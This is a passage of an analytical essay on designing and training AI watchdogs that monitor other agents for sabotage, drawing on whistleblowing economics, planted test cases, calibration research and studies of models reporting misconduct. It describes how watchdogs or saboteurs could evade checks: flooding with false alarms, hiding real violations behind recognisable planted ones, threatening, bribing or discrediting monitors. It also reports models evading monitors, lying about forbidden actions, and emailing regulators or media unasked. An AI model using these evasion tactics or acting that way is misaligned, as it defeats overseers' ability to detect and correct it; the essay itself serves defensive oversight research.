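But a watchdog that deliberately floods the company with accusations can rank its nine true ones last. If the company investigates only the first 50 of 181, it finds none of the true ones, and the watchdog can still claim to have reported them all. Ranking defeats this strategy only if the company also investigates some accusations from the bottom and penalises the watchdog for any violations it finds there. A second watchdog that ranks the same list independently would also help, if the company investigates the cases that either watchdog ranks near the top.

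Ranking cases doesn't help if a trusted watchdog leaves the decisive one off the list, because a company that only works down the list from the top will never investigate it.

### Investigations that don't depend on trust

The company can commit to checking a fixed share of accusations at random, however poor the watchdog's record, so that a watchdog can't stop investigations by flooding it with false accusations. Checking 10% of the 181 accusations gives about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the nine true ones, and checking 25% gives about a 92% chance. The company also keeps learning about the watchdog from these checks, so an honest one can regain trust after a bad month.

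A computer should choose at random which accusations to investigate. Busy people who no longer trust a watchdog will be tempted to skip accusations that look like all the others, and those are the ones that anyone flooding the system with false alarms wants them to skip.

This defence requires more investigations as the number of accusations grows. If the watchdog makes 10,000 accusations, checking 10% of them takes 1,000 investigations. A company that can carry out only 200 checks 2% of them, and its chance of finding at least one of the nine true accusations falls to about 17%. Checking a fixed share therefore requires a quota or fee to limit the number of accusations.

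To catch a single deception, the lottery must also include cases that a trusted watchdog passed as harmless. At 200 investigations per million cases, it would almost never pick the right one. But the company, like the watchdog, can often tell which jobs are important, and it can draw those more often. If the company checks 20% of the jobs that touch its safety tests, a watchdog that values its future at 19 does best to stay honest unless the lie gains it more than 3.8 (20% of 19).

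More frequent checks can't deter a watchdog that values one act of sabotage at 100, because it would lose only 19 even if it were certain to be caught. For jobs where sabotage is worth that much, the company has to examine the work itself or have several different watchdogs do so, however good any one watchdog's record is.

### Replacing a watchdog whose record falls

Replacing a watchdog limits how long it can flood the company with false alarms, but the company needs enough investigations to tell such a watchdog from one with bad luck. Suppose the company investigates 50 random accusations and replaces the watchdog if fewer than three are true. It would replace a watchdog about 68% of the time if 4% of its accusations are true, and about 11% of the time if 10% are true, which is an acceptable rate. It would almost certainly replace the watchdog in the million-case example, whose accusations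 are mostly false only because violations are rare. The company should therefore compare a watchdog's record with those of others on the same jobs instead of requiring a fixed share of its accusations to be true.

A replacement trained the same way may behave the same way, and it starts without a track record. The company should keep investigating the old watchdog's accusations after removing it. Otherwise the company discards the nine true accusations along with the 172 false ones, and the flooding has worked even though the watchdog lost its position.

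When a trusted watchdog deceives the company once, the company can replace it only after the damage is done. The threat of replacement deters only a watchdog that expects to lose something by it. If the company announces that it will retire its watchdog next month, future trust is worth nothing to that watchdog, and any deception that gains it something becomes worthwhile. The company could keep retirement dates secret or choose them at random, but a watchdog may well infer from news of a better model that it will soon be retired.

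## Accused systems that silence or discredit their accusers

A saboteur that knows how the company uses accusations might threaten a watchdog, offer it something for its silence or make its accusations look false. It might also plan its violations so that no two watchdogs can confirm each other's accusations. Economists have modelled similar behaviour in corrupt officials and abusive managers, and found that this behaviour can defeat rules that would work well if the accused did nothing.

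### How a strong response can silence complaints

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal, an agent who may be corrupt, and a monitor who knows whether he is. The principal could be a ministry, the agent one of its officials, and the monitor his colleague. The ministry first announces how often it will intervene with and without a complaint. The official then decides whether to be corrupt and tells his colleague how much he will harm her if the ministry intervenes. She complains or stays silent, and if the ministry then intervenes, the official carries out his threat. He never sees the complaint, and nobody can verify it.

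Suppose the ministry intervenes after every complaint and at no other time. Any intervention then proves that the colleague complained, so the official threatens her with severe retaliation if the ministry intervenes. She stays silent, the ministry doesn't intervene, and he remains corrupt without ever having to carry out the threat. The ministry receives no complaints, just as it would if he were honest. The journal version, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), concludes that principals who respond too strongly to information stop receiving it.

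The ministry can prevent the official from silencing his colleague by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. This makes silencing her less attractive because he can't tell these interventions from those prompted by a complaint. To keep his threat credible, he has to retaliate after both, even when she did as he asked.

An example in the paper gives payoffs that show how large the baseline rate, the rate of intervention without a complaint, has to be. Corruption is worth 5 to the official, and an intervention against him costs him 10. Each unit of harm he does to his colleague costs him 20. If the ministry intervenes against a corrupt official, his colleague gains 4 if she complained and 1 if she didn't. Let σ₁ be the intervention rate after a complaint and σ₀ the baseline rate. To keep her silent, he has to threaten her with harm of at least

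r = (4σ₁ − σ₀) ÷ (σ₁ − σ₀)

His average loss is then σ₀ × (10 + 20*r*). If he lets her complain instead, it is 10σ₁. He is corrupt if the smaller of the two is less than 5.

| Rate after a complaint | Baseline rate | Cost of silencing her | Cost of letting her complain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 | Corruption, no complaint |
| 100% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 | Corruption, no complaint |
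| 100% | 5.4% | 5.0 | 10 | Honesty |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5.0 | 5 | Honesty |
| 10% | 2% | 2.1 | 1 | Corruption, with a complaint |

The baseline rate also makes it harder to tell who complained. If the official thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleague has complained, an intervention raises his estimate to 100% under the first policy and 92% under the second, but only to 52% under the fourth. In the model, how much an intervention reveals depends on the ratio σ₁ ÷ σ₀.

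The fourth policy is best for the ministry, although it ignores half of all complaints. Acting on fewer complaints makes each intervention less revealing, so the ministry can lower its baseline rate. A lower rate is better because under a policy that works, nobody is corrupt or complains, and every intervention is against an honest official. But in this example, the rate falls only from 5.4% to 5.2%. Chassang and Padró i Miquel acknowledge that disregarding complaints looks suspicious, and say a government may prefer to act on all of them.

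### Getting complaints first, then enforcing

A real ministry doesn't know these payoffs and can't tell whether silence means that officials are honest or that potential accusers are afraid. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that a given number of complaints is compatible with any amount of corruption under any single policy with both rates strictly between 0 and 100%. They recommend starting with a ratio low enough for people to complain, then raising both rates by the same factor until complaints fall.

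The last policy in the table is a possible starting point. Under it, the official is corrupt, but his colleague complains. If the ministry multiplies both rates by five, to 50% and 10%, an intervention still reveals the same amount, so silencing her is no more attractive than before. But he now loses 5 if he lets her complain, so he stops being corrupt.

Because the ratio stays the same, complaints change only if corruption changes. If the share of monitors who complain falls from 30% to 12%, corruption must have fallen by at least 18 percentage points. This holds even if some complaints are malicious and some information leaks to officials, provided officials have had time to adapt to the new rates. The inference can fail if the ministry also changes the ratio. In one of the paper's examples, complaints fall from 70% to 30% while corruption rises from zero to 30%.

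The ministry can also add the randomness when it records complaints. Software could register a complaint 50% of the time if the colleague makes one and 5% of the time if she doesn't, without storing her answer. The ministry then acts on every registered complaint, and there is no record of her answer to leak. The ministry can still estimate what share of colleagues complained. If the software registers complaints for 14% of officials, the estimate is (14 − 5) ÷ (50 − 5), or 20%.

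In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested whether deniability increases reporting in a phone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so that anyone who complained could deny having done so. After correcting for the automatic complaints, the researchers found that reports of physical harassment rose by 290% (from 1.5% among workers who were asked directly), of sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and of threats by 45% (from 9.9%). Leaving out the names of workers' teams and supervisors had no significant effect. The experiment is good evidence that deniability makes people more willing to report, but nobody checked whether the additional reports were true.

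Laboratory experiments in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) also found that this method works better than asking directly. An older method, in which respondents roll a die and answer "yes" on certain numbers whatever the truth, did better than the paper's theory predicted, but frightened respondents can ignore the die. A company that wants to give its watchdog deniability should therefore add the randomness itself instead of relying on the watchdog to add it.

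There is less evidence from actual enforcement. In Britain, the panel that reviews company accounts used to investigate only after complaints and received about four a year. From 2005 it also investigated many firms without a complaint, and complaints rose to about 50 a year. Auditors may have become more willing to complain about a firm once an investigation no longer suggested that its auditor had complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only an anecdote, since European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

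### Why several accusers may be less credible than one

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how waiting for several accusers, so that a company doesn't rely on one frightened accuser, can fail. In the model, a manager can commit an offence against each of two employees, and each employee knows only what happened to her. If she accuses him and he isn't convicted, he retaliates. Employees may also have private reasons for wanting him convicted or acquitted, such as a grudge.

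The judge can combine the accusations or treat each charge separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager committed each of two offences, independently, and conviction requires a 90% chance of guilt. Neither charge is enough by itself, but there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one offence. Some legal scholars have argued for conviction in such cases. Pei and Strulovici object that this argument treats the offences and the quality of the accusations as fixed, although both depend on how the judge decides.

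If the judge combines the charges and the punishment is severe, one accusation can't be enough to convict. If it were, two would make conviction certain, and the manager would never risk an offence. Every accusation would then be false, so the judge wouldn't convict. Conviction therefore takes two accusations, and the manager can limit his risk by harming only one employee.

This restraint creates a negative correlation between what the employees know. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager harms one of them, and each is equally likely to be the victim. A victim knows that the other employee is unharmed, so she expects to be alone in accusing him and to suffer retaliation. An unharmed employee thinks there is a 43% chance that the other is a victim, so she has more reason to expect support. Each employee wants to accuse him only if the other does, so victims become less willing to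 accuse him and unharmed employees with a grudge become more willing.

As the punishment becomes more severe, victims and unharmed employees become almost equally likely to accuse the manager, so even two accusations are almost no evidence of guilt. The judge convicts only if guilt is probable enough, so in equilibrium the probability of an offence must be close to the standard of proof even before the judge considers the accusations. If that standard is 95%, the manager offends about 95% of the time. With more employees, the judge convicts only if all of them accuse the manager. These accusations together are less informative than two would be, and offences become still more common.

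A desire to tell the truth helps only if it is strong. Suppose the standard of proof is 95% and a victim values making a true accusation a tenth as much as avoiding retaliation. Pei and Strulovici's formula implies that she is then at most 1.12 times as likely to accuse the manager as an unharmed employee is. This limit rises to about 2.2 if she values a true accusation half as much as avoiding retaliation, and there is no limit at roughly nine tenths.

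These results concern perfectly rational people who face extreme punishments. The Bangladeshi survey doesn't test them directly, but its data point the same way. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that a team with at least one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second. About 7.7% of workers reported such harassment. If each worker faced that risk independently, the chance would be about 22% in a team of seven, the average number surveyed. The comparison is rough because teams varied in size and the estimates are noisy. Whatever the reason for the pattern, a firm that waited for two accusers would miss most cases.

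### Separate charges or lighter punishment

Pei and Strulovici find that treating each charge separately restores the value of accusations. One accusation can then lead to conviction, and a second raises the manager's risk of conviction as much as the first. The manager therefore gains nothing by limiting himself to one victim, so a victim learns nothing about whether the other employee will support her. As the punishment grows, accusations become highly informative and offences become rare.

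The disadvantage is that some verdicts look absurd. Suppose conviction requires a probability above 50%, and a manager committed at most one of two offences, with a 49.5% chance of each. He goes free, although he is 99% likely to be guilty of something. Another manager, with a 51% chance of having committed a single offence, is convicted. A judge or company would find it hard to keep to such a rule.

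If the judge has to combine the charges, a lighter punishment can reduce offending. Within a certain range, one accusation is sometimes enough to convict, and a second adds less to the risk of conviction than the first. A manager who offends at all then does best to harm both employees. Each victim can expect the other's support, so accusations become more credible and fewer managers offend.

A lighter punishment may deter less, and the model partly supports this objection. The managers who still offend have two victims instead of one. If the punishment hurts a manager less than he gains from a single offence, he has no reason not to offend. The right range of punishments depends on how much he gains, which the judge may not know.

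*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, also suggests giving each manager fewer subordinates or paying an employee who is the only one to accuse a manager. Such payments offset the retaliation, but they are expensive and give the manager and his accuser a reason to collude.

### What carries over to watchdog AIs

Both models concern people, so applying them to AI systems is an inference. A coding agent can probably notice when the company revokes its access, and if only one watchdog reads its logs, it can guess who accused it. Keeping the report secret may not protect the watchdog, since the official in the ministry model never sees the complaint either. Using several watchdogs would help, as would responding at fixed times instead of straight after a report.

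Retaliation is less certain, because the accused system has to survive the intervention, or have copies that act for it, and the watchdog has to care about something they can damage. Retaliation can't deter a watchdog that cares only about its score unless the accused system can affect that score, for example by reviewing the watchdog's work or tampering with its training data. A threat of retaliation also has to reach the watchdog. The accused system could write the threat in the log that the watchdog reads, but investigators could read it there too.

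An AI system that can retaliate against a watchdog may need little effort to do so, since a false accusation takes only a few lines. If the official lost 2 instead of 20 for each unit of harm, a ministry that acted on every complaint would need a baseline rate of 25% instead of 5.4%.

The accused could also offer something in return for silence, such as ignoring the watchdog's own violations. Successful threats needn't be carried out often, whereas a bribe has to be paid whenever silence works. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore concentrate on threats, but bribes may be cheap for AI systems. Under the ministry's best policy, suppose the official can reward his colleague whenever there is no intervention, and each unit of reward costs him 1. He has to offer about 4.3, and his average cost, including interventions, is about 4.6. That is less than the 5 he gains from corruption, so a baseline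 rate that defeats his threats doesn't defeat his bribes. (This extension isn't in the paper.)

Random interventions would be a large burden for a company with a watchdog. In the million-case example, suspending 5.4% of the agents that the watchdog didn't accuse would mean about 53,000 suspensions, nearly all of harmless agents. If the company instead used its 200 investigations to hide the accusations, and kept the ratio at 9.7, 182 of them would go to cases without an accusation. The company also couldn't learn much from changes in the number of accusations, because if all sabotage stopped, accusations would fall by about 89 per million jobs, less than the typical random variation of about 100.

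A company can largely control which systems communicate with its watchdog and which can modify it, whereas a ministry can't stop an official from meeting his colleague. Cutting those connections would usually take fewer resources than random interventions. The company would need random interventions mainly where it can't cut the connections, such as when two systems have to review each other's work.

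Pei and Strulovici's argument doesn't apply directly to watchdogs that read the same logs, because they can all see the same violation. It fits better if each watchdog covers a different part of the company and copies of one model work in every part. If the company retires the model only after two watchdogs accuse it, copies that can coordinate could limit their sabotage to one watchdog's area. That watchdog would then have to accuse the model without support from the others. Even if the model can't retaliate, the company may itself penalise the watchdog by scoring it on agreement with the others.

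Treating each accusation separately would remove the advantage of such restraint, but a company could hardly keep running a model that was 99% likely to have sabotaged something. Shutting a system down also prevents further harm, whether or not the threat of shutdown deters it. A lighter response is therefore riskier for a company than for Pei and Strulovici's judge, unless the response is graded and its first step stops the sabotage. Deterrence may not work at all, because nobody knows whether a given AI system would weigh the risk of shutdown as the manager weighs punishment.

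### Making an honest watchdog look unreliable

An accused system that can't threaten or bribe a watchdog may still be able to discredit it. A saboteur could provoke false alarms from an honest watchdog by filling its own logs with harmless work that looks like sabotage. For example, it could write a plan to disable a safety test and never carry out the plan. Investigators would clear the saboteur each time, and the company would come to distrust the watchdog.

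The company can look for this by checking which models the false alarms concern. If most of them concern one model, while the watchdog's accusations against other models doing similar work usually hold up, that model may be at fault. The company could also treat writing a misleading plan as a violation in itself, which it can establish from the logs without having to prove what the agent intended to do later.

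## Training on cases with known answers

A company that waits for real cases to be settled gets few answers, and an accused system may make some of those unreliable. The company can also create its own cases by staging an act of sabotage and giving the log to the watchdog. It then knows the right verdict in advance and can score the watchdog's report without an investigation. It can use such cases to measure or train the watchdog, but the training helps only if the watchdog behaves the same way in real cases, including those where nobody can check its accusations.

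### Paying a reporter and training a model

Takáts's bank and Boutilier's forecaster know how their pay depends on their reports and choose their reports to increase it. A language model in training needn't know the scoring rule or aim for a high score, because training makes whatever outputs scored well more likely.

A bank that faces a 2% chance of an investigation allows for that chance in every report, but training responds only to the cases that the company scores. If investigators draw 200 of a million cases by lottery, only those 200 shape the watchdog. What it learns should still suit the rest, as long as the 200 are a fair sample. But investigators won't be able to settle every case they draw. Suppose they give up on 50 because those cases concern what an agent would do under conditions that never arose. The watchdog then learns only from the other 150, although the company most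 needs its honesty in cases like the 50.

Several habits would earn the same score on the 150 cases. The watchdog might always report what it believes, or it might report what investigators are likely to confirm. It might also report what it believes when a case looks checkable, and otherwise report whatever suits some aim of its own. Rewards can't favor one habit over another when both always earn the same score, so which one the model learns depends on its earlier training and on which is easiest to learn.

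Training on cases with known answers may work better than payment theory predicts. A reporter that cares only about its payment has no reason to be honest when it knows that nobody can check, but a trained watchdog might be honest out of habit. However, the habit it learned might resemble honesty only in the cases that someone scored.

### Planting violations among real jobs

To build a planted case, the company gives an agent an ordinary job in a sealed copy of its systems and tells it to weaken a safety test along the way. A second agent does the same job honestly to provide a harmless log for comparison. Software inserts both logs into the watchdog's queue at random, in the same format as the others, and keeps a list of the answers. When the watchdog reports on them, the software scores the reports against the list and withholds any accusation from the staff so that nobody acts on it.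 The company should reserve some planted cases only for measurement, since a watchdog may learn to recognise the ones it has trained on.

Anthropic built similar cases for the Claude 4 system card, its 2025 report on the models' safety testing, but used them to test the saboteur rather than the watchdog. It told each agent to complete a long main task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a monitor, which flagged about 1% of harmless logs. Claude Opus 4 never completed a side task unnoticed when the monitor could read its reasoning, but did so in 19% of attempts when the monitor couldn't. The sabotage was often crude, so a watchdog trained on cases like these would mainly learn to catch careless saboteurs. In a task that called for leaking one access key, for example, Opus 4 sent that key unencrypted, along with four others.

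Planted cases reveal the violations a watchdog misses. In the million-case example, the company would have to investigate about 99,000 cases the watchdog didn't flag to expect to find one miss. If it instead plants 1,000 violations and the watchdog catches 90% of them, the company learns of about 100 misses and can estimate that the catch rate is between about 88% and 92%. Far fewer planted cases are enough to detect a lazy watchdog. With 20 planted violations, the company could suspect any watchdog that catches fewer than 15. It would wrongly suspect a watchdog that catches 90% of violations about 1% of the time, and would overlook one that catches 50% about 2% of the time.

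The company has less need for planted cases when measuring false alarms. If it is confident that violations are rare, it can assume that nearly all real jobs are harmless, so the share of jobs in which the watchdog accuses an agent is close to the false alarm rate. Planted harmless cases are still useful for testing difficult judgements, such as whether the watchdog accuses an agent that removed a faulty safety test with permission.

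Airports use the same method to test luggage screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the real contents again. If the screener lets the bag through, a message reports the miss. This lets the airport measure how often screeners miss threats, even though most of them will never see a real bomb.

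Suppose, with invented figures, that a screener checks 1,000 bags a day and the software inserts an artificial threat into one in 50. After ten days, the screener has seen 200 artificial threats. If 30 got through, the miss rate is 15%, give or take five percentage points, and the airport can estimate this even if no real threat has come through. Screeners know that the software inserts threats but not which bags it chooses, so they have to examine every bag as if it might be a test.

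### Correcting for the mix

Training on planted cases can make the watchdog accuse too readily if violations are more common in training than in real jobs. Suppose one in 10,000 real jobs involves a violation, but the company trains the watchdog on equal numbers of violations and harmless cases. It sets penalties in proportion to the harm, with 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The watchdog learns to accuse on such weak evidence that, in real jobs, it would accuse an agent with a one in 90,000 chance of being a saboteur.

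Let *R*_real be the number of harmless cases per violation among real jobs, and *R*_train the same ratio in training. To produce the right intervention threshold, the company has to set

false alarm penalty ÷ miss penalty = (C_false ÷ C_miss) × R_real ÷ R_train

With an even mix, the training penalty for a false alarm has to be (1 ÷ 9) × 9,999, or 1,111, times the penalty for a miss, although in reality a miss does nine times as much harm. Probability reports need a similar correction. If a watchdog has learned from an even mix to report 90%, the same evidence implies a probability of only 0.09% among real jobs.

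The company can make these corrections only if it knows the base rate. If violations are ten times as common as it assumed, a watchdog trained with the 1,111 ratio will stay silent about any agent with less than a 53% chance of being a saboteur.

### When planted cases differ from real ones

Planted cases can deter a watchdog that wants to hide sabotage, as long as it can't recognise them. If the company adds 1,000 planted violations to the 100 real ones, a watchdog that hides one at random has a 91% chance of hiding a planted one and receiving the penalty.

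That protection weakens quickly if the watchdog notices differences between real and planted violations. Suppose some detail of a log is 20 times as common in real violations as in planted ones. Seeing it lowers the chance that the violation is planted from 91% to 33%. If the detail is 1,000 times as common, the chance falls to 1%. The watchdog can then report nearly every planted violation and hide the real ones, and the company would measure an excellent catch rate. A watchdog that wants to protect one particular agent may not need such clues if it knows which jobs that agent has done.

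AI-written test cases contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that tests one AI system by having another invent scenarios and play the human user. In the user messages this second system wrote, the word "curious" was 233 times as frequent as in real human chats, and there were 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some scenarios contained dates from before the end of the tested model's training data, so they couldn't be current. A company can remove each clue it finds, but a more capable watchdog may find ones the company missed.

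The company can test whether planted harmless logs are recognizable by asking a separate model to tell them from real ones. If that model does better than chance, the watchdog probably could too. The test is weaker for planted violations, because the company has few real violations to compare them with. A result no better than chance is only mildly reassuring if the watchdog is more capable than the separate model.

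If the company writes all its planted sabotage with the same model, even a watchdog that isn't trying to deceive may learn to recognise that model's style instead of sabotage. Similarly, if images inserted into X-ray scans had visible edges, screeners would learn to look for the edges.

The other weakness is that nobody knows what real sabotage by a capable AI system will look like. Airports can X-ray real weapons, but a company has to imagine many of the violations it plants. Suppose the watchdog catches 90% of sabotage that resembles the planted cases and 20% of other sabotage. If only 40% of real sabotage resembles the planted cases, the watchdog catches 48% overall, while the company still measures 90%. More planted cases of the same kind would make the 90% estimate more precise but no closer to 48%. AI companies already test their monitors with synthetic transcripts, but GovAI's *Evaluating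 Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that they publish too little for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works.

### Does calibration carry over?

Experiments on ordinary questions offer some evidence about whether good reporting extends beyond the training cases. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was

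c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states that probability, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

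Damani and colleagues showed that this doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty instead of a squared one, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. A watchdog that chose its own accusations would have the same incentive, because it could avoid losses by making absurd accusations and giving each one a probability of 0.

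For the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

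| Training reward | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on the other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correct answers minus the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, where the error was about half that of the untrained model but seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The error on these questions averaged 21 percentage points, which would be serious for a watchdog whose company acts when the probability reaches 10%. Training with the usual reward for correct answers worsened calibration on the other question sets, so a company that trains a watchdog only to give correct verdicts might make its stated probabilities less reliable on cases unlike those in training.

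The calibration reward had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% with the usual reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses a reward of the same form but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. Both methods concern a model's confidence in its own answers to ordinary questions, not accusations against other systems. The model also had no incentive to report a wrong probability, since that would only worsen its score. The results therefore show that training can make a model better at judging uncertainty, but not what would happen if a watchdog wanted to mislead.

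All of the unfamiliar questions also had known answers, because the researchers needed them to measure the error. Any test of carry-over has to use such questions. Peer prediction doesn't need known answers for training, but Qiu and colleagues still needed them to check whether the training had worked.

A company can get some idea of how a watchdog will do on cases nobody can check by training it on violations that are easy to confirm and testing it on ones that take weeks to confirm. If the watchdog catches 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, the company should expect it to do even worse on sabotage that no investigation could confirm. If there is no drop, that is encouraging, but the watchdog may still treat a case differently when it can tell that nobody will ever settle it.

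### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried to train honesty without knowing the truth in each case. In 2025 its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession", a separate report on its own behaviour. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, in a quarter of the training the model performed a task and then reported whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. The researchers scored the confession separately from the task and, according to OpenAI, rewarded it only for honesty.

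A model that confesses keeps whatever reward it earned by misbehaving. The researchers, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in. Suppose a model earns 1 by cheating on a task and could earn 0.2 for an honest confession. If confessing meant losing the task reward, it would earn 0.2 by confessing and 1 by hiding the cheating. Because it keeps the task reward, it earns 1.2 by confessing. Keeping the reward removes a reason to hide the cheating, but it doesn't discourage the cheating itself.

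OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that confession training works without labels showing whether the model broke a rule. The training rewards a structured account, supported by evidence, of what the model believes it did. Early results suggest that confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning before its original answer.

Like confessions, a watchdog's accusations lack labels, but the evidence and incentives differ. A model that confesses took the actions itself, and much of the evidence is in its own log. If training rewards honest denials as much as honest confessions, the model has no obvious incentive to admit to something it didn't do. A watchdog has to infer what another system intends, and it may gain from that system's removal. Rewarding detailed accusations that nobody checks could therefore produce invented reports like those that overwhelmed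 curl's maintainers.

The honesty of self-reports varies greatly between models. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested four openly available models in scenarios where an agent read a fact showing that an action was forbidden. The agents took the action anyway in 2% to 13% of runs. The share of false reports after these violations was 5% for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. Agents that asked for permission after acting lied in 70% of their reports, compared with 8% for the others. A watchdog could look for these late requests, which are visible in the log whatever the agent later reports.

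In 2026, other researchers trained agents to raise an alarm while misbehaving, and found that far fewer of the agents' attacks in test environments went undetected. This is also self-reporting, which doesn't show how honest an agent would be about a rival.

In May 2025, researchers tried offering models money without training them. They told several models they could earn a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment, meaning a conflict between their behaviour and what people want from AI systems. Two Gemini models claimed a reward, mostly for minor faults such as making things up, and the researchers spent the money roughly as the models requested. According to one of the reports, a prize for compelling evidence encourages exaggeration. The experiment was too small to show whether money matters to a model, since most models reported nothing and the researchers got similar answers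 when they said the offer was only a test.

### What models report without a designed reward

Some models accuse people of wrongdoing even though nobody has deliberately rewarded them for it. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a simulated drug company and found evidence that executives were hiding deaths in a clinical trial. Its instructions included the line "act boldly in service of your values". It emailed its findings to regulators and copied in a news organisation before anyone could intervene.

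Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising and drastic actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 for Claude Opus 4 and between 36 and 45 for each of three other Claude models. These counts include actions other than whistleblowing. Anthropic thought whistleblowing might be right in principle, but warned that it could go wrong when the model had incomplete or misleading information.

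The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, a benchmark that uses similar documents about a drug company and counts how often models contact outsiders. *How often do LLMs snitch* (Willison, 2025) gives the results for the scenario in which models had email and instructions to act boldly. Across all models, 77.8% of runs included contact with the government and 18.9% included contact with the media. Four models contacted the government every time, while o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. In July 2025, Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reported that Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of runs and the media in 80%.

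Willison regarded the exercise as play-acting, because the models received incriminating documents, an email tool and instructions to follow their conscience. All of SnitchBench's documents describe real wrongdoing, which is a further problem for a company choosing a watchdog. A model that emailed the authorities about every company would score 100%, the same as one that reported only guilty companies.

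Small changes to the test can eliminate whistleblowing. *What can be learned from scary demos* looked at a version in which Claude Opus 4 had a command line instead of email. Some of the documents the model read said that executives planned to shut it down, and its instructions told it to decide for itself how to use its tools. When the researcher dropped that instruction and combined the logging tool with the command line, the whistleblowing disappeared. Each run lasted at most four turns, so the test may have missed up to half of the reports, but the researcher didn't think this changed the conclusion. When asked, every model tested also classified all of the prompts as tests. Planted cases like these would therefore reveal little about what a watchdog does in real work.

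Anthropic later ran controlled tests in which it gave models routine tasks in fictional organisations, hid troubling information among the documents, and changed one feature at a time. Some versions contained no wrongdoing. In one, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was safe but also included messages about keeping it quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often than when it had done something wrong. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models respond partly to how such stories usually go. A watchdog with the same tendency would sometimes accuse an innocent agent because its log resembled the start of a typical scandal.

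Models were also less likely to report a problem outside the organisation when its leaders seemed uninvolved, and preferred to report it internally. When they were working as assistants to a person, they were less likely to act themselves and usually told that person instead.

The 2026 case study *Why Did My Model Do That* also suggests that whether models disclose misconduct depends on the recipient. One model disclosed a company's misconduct to a reporter in 29% of runs and to a regulator in 23%, but more often to people with money at stake. It gave many reasons at once for its disclosures, and those it mentioned most often weren't the ones that most affected whether it disclosed. Asking a watchdog why it made an accusation may therefore not reveal what prompted it. In the same study, Kimi K2.5 disclosed misconduct at a substantial rate, but DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

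These tests concern accusations against people. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) is closer to a watchdog's task because it placed AI agents in teams with another agent that cheated. Of the agents that expected an auditor, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate varied far more between models. Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90.0% of its reports when it did not expect an auditor and 96.7% when it did, and Claude Sonnet in 86.7% either way. The other models' rates ranged from 0% to 20.0%.

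Under payment theory, the auditor should have had a larger effect, although the agents faced no stated penalty for keeping quiet. The result fits the view that what a model reports depends mainly on its training. It doesn't show which model would make the best watchdog, because these rates, like SnitchBench's, come only from cases of real wrongdoing.

### The case for AI whistleblowers

Developers generally regard this behaviour as a fault. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) lists coaching whistleblowers among four failures of leading models, alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still calls whistleblowing unintended and advises against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution.

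*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI companies should instead train their systems to report misconduct through approved channels. The proposal covers agents that come across misconduct by people or other AI systems while doing other work, so it would supplement dedicated watchdogs. As agents take over research, employees may no longer know enough about daily operations to notice a theft or a breach of safety rules, while the agents will be reading the files and messages that contain the evidence. Human whistleblowers also risk their careers. An agent that reports only to its user may alert the culprit.

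In the essay's example, an agent finds that a colleague has removed three cases from a safety test, describing them as unreliable. A hasty agent would report sabotage. According to the essay, the agent should look further, find that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and file no report. A company could plant two versions of this case, identical except that in one the approval is forged and no new tests exist. An agent that responds only to suspicious-sounding words would treat both the same way.

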